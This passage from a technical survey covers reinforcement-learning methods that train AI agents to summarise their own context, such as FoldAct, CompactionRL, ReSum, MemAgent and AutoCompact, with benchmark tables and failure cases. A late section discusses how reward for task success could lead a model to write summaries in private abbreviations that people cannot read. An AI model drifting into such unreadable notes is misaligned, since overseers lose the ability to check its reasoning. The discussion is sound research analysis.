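$A^{\text{loc}}$ is the credit calculated within one part, $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in later parts, and $\gamma\lambda$ is slightly below 1. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.9999, a summary followed by 5,000 more tokens would keep 61% of its credit, and one followed by 20,000 would keep 14%. Li and colleagues chose not to reward summary quality separately because a hand-designed measure might not reflect which details the agent will need.

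*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) points out that if summaries make up 10% of what an agent writes, they get only about 10% of the training signal, although everything afterwards depends on them. The method calculates the loss for summaries separately and adds a bonus when the agent used a summary and the task succeeded, whether or not the summary was true.

### What training adds to prompting

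Sun and colleagues compared several agents built on one model with 36 billion parameters. They used 150 questions from BrowseComp+ and the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The trained agents in this table all had the same kind of reinforcement learning, with a reward for the final result:

| Agent | BrowseComp+, prompted | BrowseComp+, trained | SWE-bench, prompted | SWE-bench, trained |
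|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, up to 327,000 tokens | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Full history, up to 32,000 tokens | 28.6% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 48.0% |
| Chain of summaries, 32,000 at a time | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Context folding, 32,000 at a time | 42.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |

Before training, the agent that used a chain of summaries scored 9.2 points lower than the agent with the long full history on BrowseComp+ and 6.4 points lower on SWE-bench. Training reduced these gaps to 1.3 and 2.4 points, as we would expect if the agent had learned to work from its own summaries. However, the agent with a short history and no summaries gained 16 points on BrowseComp+, more than any other, so much of the improvement there may come from learning to search within a small budget. The SWE-bench results are better evidence, because both agents that used summaries gained more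 than either agent that didn't.

The folding agent did better still, at 62.0% and 58.0%, when Sun and colleagues added penalties for filling up the main thread, straying from a branch's sub-task and making failed tool calls. Training with the final reward alone produced more right answers but lowered the share of BrowseComp+ runs that finished within the context limit from 80.6% to 73.8%, so rewarding success didn't by itself teach the agent to manage its context well. With the penalties, the share rose to 93.5%.

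CompactionRL produced gains of a similar size when compared with prompted compaction on the same models. GLM-4.5-Air rose from 59.8% to 66.4% on 200 of the SWE-bench problems, and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The smaller GLM-4.7-Flash gained 5.5 and 6.7 points on the same two benchmarks. Li and colleagues, some of whom did the work as interns at the GLM developer Z.AI, say the method was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. The gains were measured on these two smaller models, so they don't show how much the method contributed to GLM-5.2. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the software company Cursor also trains its Composer model with self-summarisation inside the reinforcement learning loop.

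None of these comparisons separates better reading of summaries from better writing. ReSum comes closer, because one fixed model wrote the summaries for every agent. The table gives each agent's average score on GAIA, BrowseComp and a Chinese version of BrowseComp. Every agent worked from summaries in the test, whatever its training:

| Size of agent | No reinforcement learning | Trained without summaries | Trained with summaries |
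|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 22.5% |
| 7 billion | 22.2% | 23.7% | 27.3% |
| 30 billion | 29.1% | 30.9% | 33.4% |

Training without summaries added about two points on average, and training with them added about 4.4. This 2.4-point difference is some of the best evidence that practice with summaries as input helps, because better writing can't explain it. But summaries also let the agent continue past its context limit during training, so it practised on longer searches, which may explain some of the difference.

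The quality of the summaries often mattered more than this training. The unchanged 3-billion-parameter agent scored 27.5% on GAIA with summaries from a general model with 30 billion parameters and 40.5% with summaries from one with 120 billion. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 50.5% of SWE-bench problems with its own summaries and 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B. The model should have done better with its own summaries if unfamiliar wording had been the main difficulty.

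### Documents far longer than those in training

MemAgent works much like the chain for the bridge file. It reads a document 5,000 tokens at a time, rewrites a memory of at most 1,024 tokens each time, then answers a question from the memory alone. Yu and colleagues trained it on documents of up to 60,000 tokens, which need about 12 updates. They tested it on questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia passages hidden among irrelevant ones. For comparison, they gave the same base model the eight passages a search method ranked highest.

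| Length of document in tokens | 7,000 | 56,000 | 448,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory updates (approximate) | 2 | 12 | 90 | 700 |
| Trained MemAgent, 14 billion parameters | 80.5% | 83.6% | 79.7% | 71.1% |
| Base model with eight retrieved passages | 78.1% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 64.8% |

As the number of updates rose from 12 to 700, the trained agent lost about 15% of its correct answers, or roughly 0.02% per extra update, far below the 1% failure rate assumed for the bridge program. The training mattered, because the same procedure without reinforcement learning got substantially worse as documents grew longer. The training also carried over to heights nearly 60 times those it covered, a much larger step than the one from height 1 to heights 2 and 3 in OpenAI's book system.

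The task is easier than summarising a bridge file, though, because the model knows the question from the start and most of the text is irrelevant. The right update is often to leave the memory unchanged. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, the model had no question to guide it, and two-thirds of the details disappeared. An agent that had reduced the bridge file to notes on winter repairs would probably do badly on a later question about load limits.

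Sun and colleagues also tested their agent outside its training conditions. They had trained it on tasks with at most ten branches, but when they combined 50 questions into one task, it opened an average of 32.6 branches. They report that the advantage of folding grew as they combined more questions.

One of the MemAgent failures published by Yu and colleagues shows how a chain of calls can lose a fact and later replace it with a false one. The model was asked for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier had worked as a software engineer. By the time it read that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai, its memory was nearly full of information about irrelevant companies. It added the new fact at the end, where the length limit cut it off. The memory still contained a line saying that "the company's" headquarters was in Faridabad, and in a later call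 the model interpreted this as referring to Tata. When it then read that Warrier had worked for Tata, it relied on its memory and settled on Faridabad.

This is an inherited error, similar to the mistake Douglas and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own guess as a report. Another failure involved no false statement. The model read that Brian Doyle-Murray is Bill Murray's older brother, but it had discarded this fact by the time it learned, 72 updates later, that the question was about Doyle-Murray. An agent able to search the document again could have recovered the fact.

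### Training inputs that keep changing

These methods reduce input shift because the agent trains on text that a recent version of itself wrote. In the total variation bound, the gap between training and use is then the difference between the outputs of the model's last few versions, which is smaller than the difference between people's writing and the model's. This applies only to tasks like those in training, since an agent trained on software problems may never have seen its own summary of an inspection report.

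As in DAgger, the inputs change whenever the model does, but a reward-trained agent has no expert to correct it. Shao and colleagues warn of a cycle in which poor summaries lose information, the agent succeeds less often, and training on the failures makes the next summaries worse. They call this self-conditioning, though Sinha and colleagues use that name for a different effect. Wu, Li and colleagues saw training collapse in small agents that used another method, MEM1, but they attribute it to the complexity of the procedure. Their own method avoids part of the problem by keeping the summary writer fixed.

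FoldAct adds a *consistency loss* meant to prevent the circle. Training keeps the full history and penalises the model when its predictions from the summary differ from those it would make from the full history. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 26.7% to 29.5%. On PopQA, a set of simpler factual questions, the share fell from 29.2% to 29.0%. The penalty should encourage the model to treat its summaries as it would the full history, but the training tasks have to be short enough for that history to fit.

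### Task success instead of a person's answer

The reward defines a good output as one that leads to success, so the target is clear even for inputs unlike any that a person has answered. But the model is then no longer a predictor of what people would write.

One of MemAgent's published failures shows how imitating people and earning reward can require different answers. The question was how many people live in the "country" that contains Brown State Fishing Lake, and the model gave the population of the United States. The reference answer was 9,984, the population of Brown County, Kansas. Yu and colleagues treat this as a failure to revise an early assumption. But "country" is probably a misprint for "county", and most people would have read the question as the model did, so a good imitator of people should give the same answer even though it is scored as wrong.

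Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, trained a coding agent first by imitation and then by reward. In the imitation stage, a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, checked the agent's decisions about when to summarise, its summaries, and its first actions afterwards. The stronger model replaced bad outputs before they took effect, and the agent continued from the corrected version. This is close to DAgger with a model as the expert. Imitating the 1,052 corrected runs raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 30.4% to 32.2%. An imitation method that inserted summaries into finished runs reached 31.0%, so correcting the agent as it worked helped only slightly. Reinforcement learning then raised the score from 32.2% to 39.6%.

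The reward stage also gave the agent a lot of practice at coding, so the larger gain from reward doesn't show that imitation teaches summarising badly. The final agent solved fewer problems when the researchers made it ignore its own summaries and keep its full history, so the summaries helped.

Training by reward also requires a way to check the result. A program can test repaired software in minutes, but to score a list of urgent bridge defects, an engineer would have to read all 1,000 pages to learn which defects are urgent. Developers could train on a few files that engineers have already studied, but a correct final list would not guarantee that the agent's notes along the way were accurate.

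A reward for success doesn't require the summaries to be readable by people. Krueger and colleagues' worry about incentives applies more here than it did to the book system, because the final reward covers every call in the run. A model that shortened "probably replaced, record unclear" to a private abbreviation would lose no reward if its later calls could still use it. OpenAI's book team penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, and Yu and colleagues use a small penalty of this kind, but Sun and colleagues use none, and neither does AutoCompact.

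No published study appears to have asked people to check whether such summaries are accurate or easy to follow. The indirect evidence is mildly reassuring. MemAgent's published memories are in ordinary English, so a reader can trace the error about Faridabad. The trained 14-billion-parameter agent also recovered slightly more of the wording of reference summaries than its base model did, 21.8% against 19.0% for government reports and 31.4% against 29.1% for meetings. But longer summaries tend to score higher on this measure, and it was applied to the final output rather than the memory. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues report that reward improved AutoCompact's handling of summaries, but they judged this partly by how often a summary omitted relevant information or the next step, a measure that would not catch false statements.

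Other researchers train the summary writer without the final reward. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains a separate summariser on how a fixed solver continues from its summaries. *SUMONE* (2026) hides parts of an agent's record and trains a summariser through reconstructing them, without human summaries or running the agent's task. This training target is closer to faithfulness than to task success. A model would need a summary that mentions the crack to fill in the hidden description from page 412, even if nobody had yet asked about pier 6.
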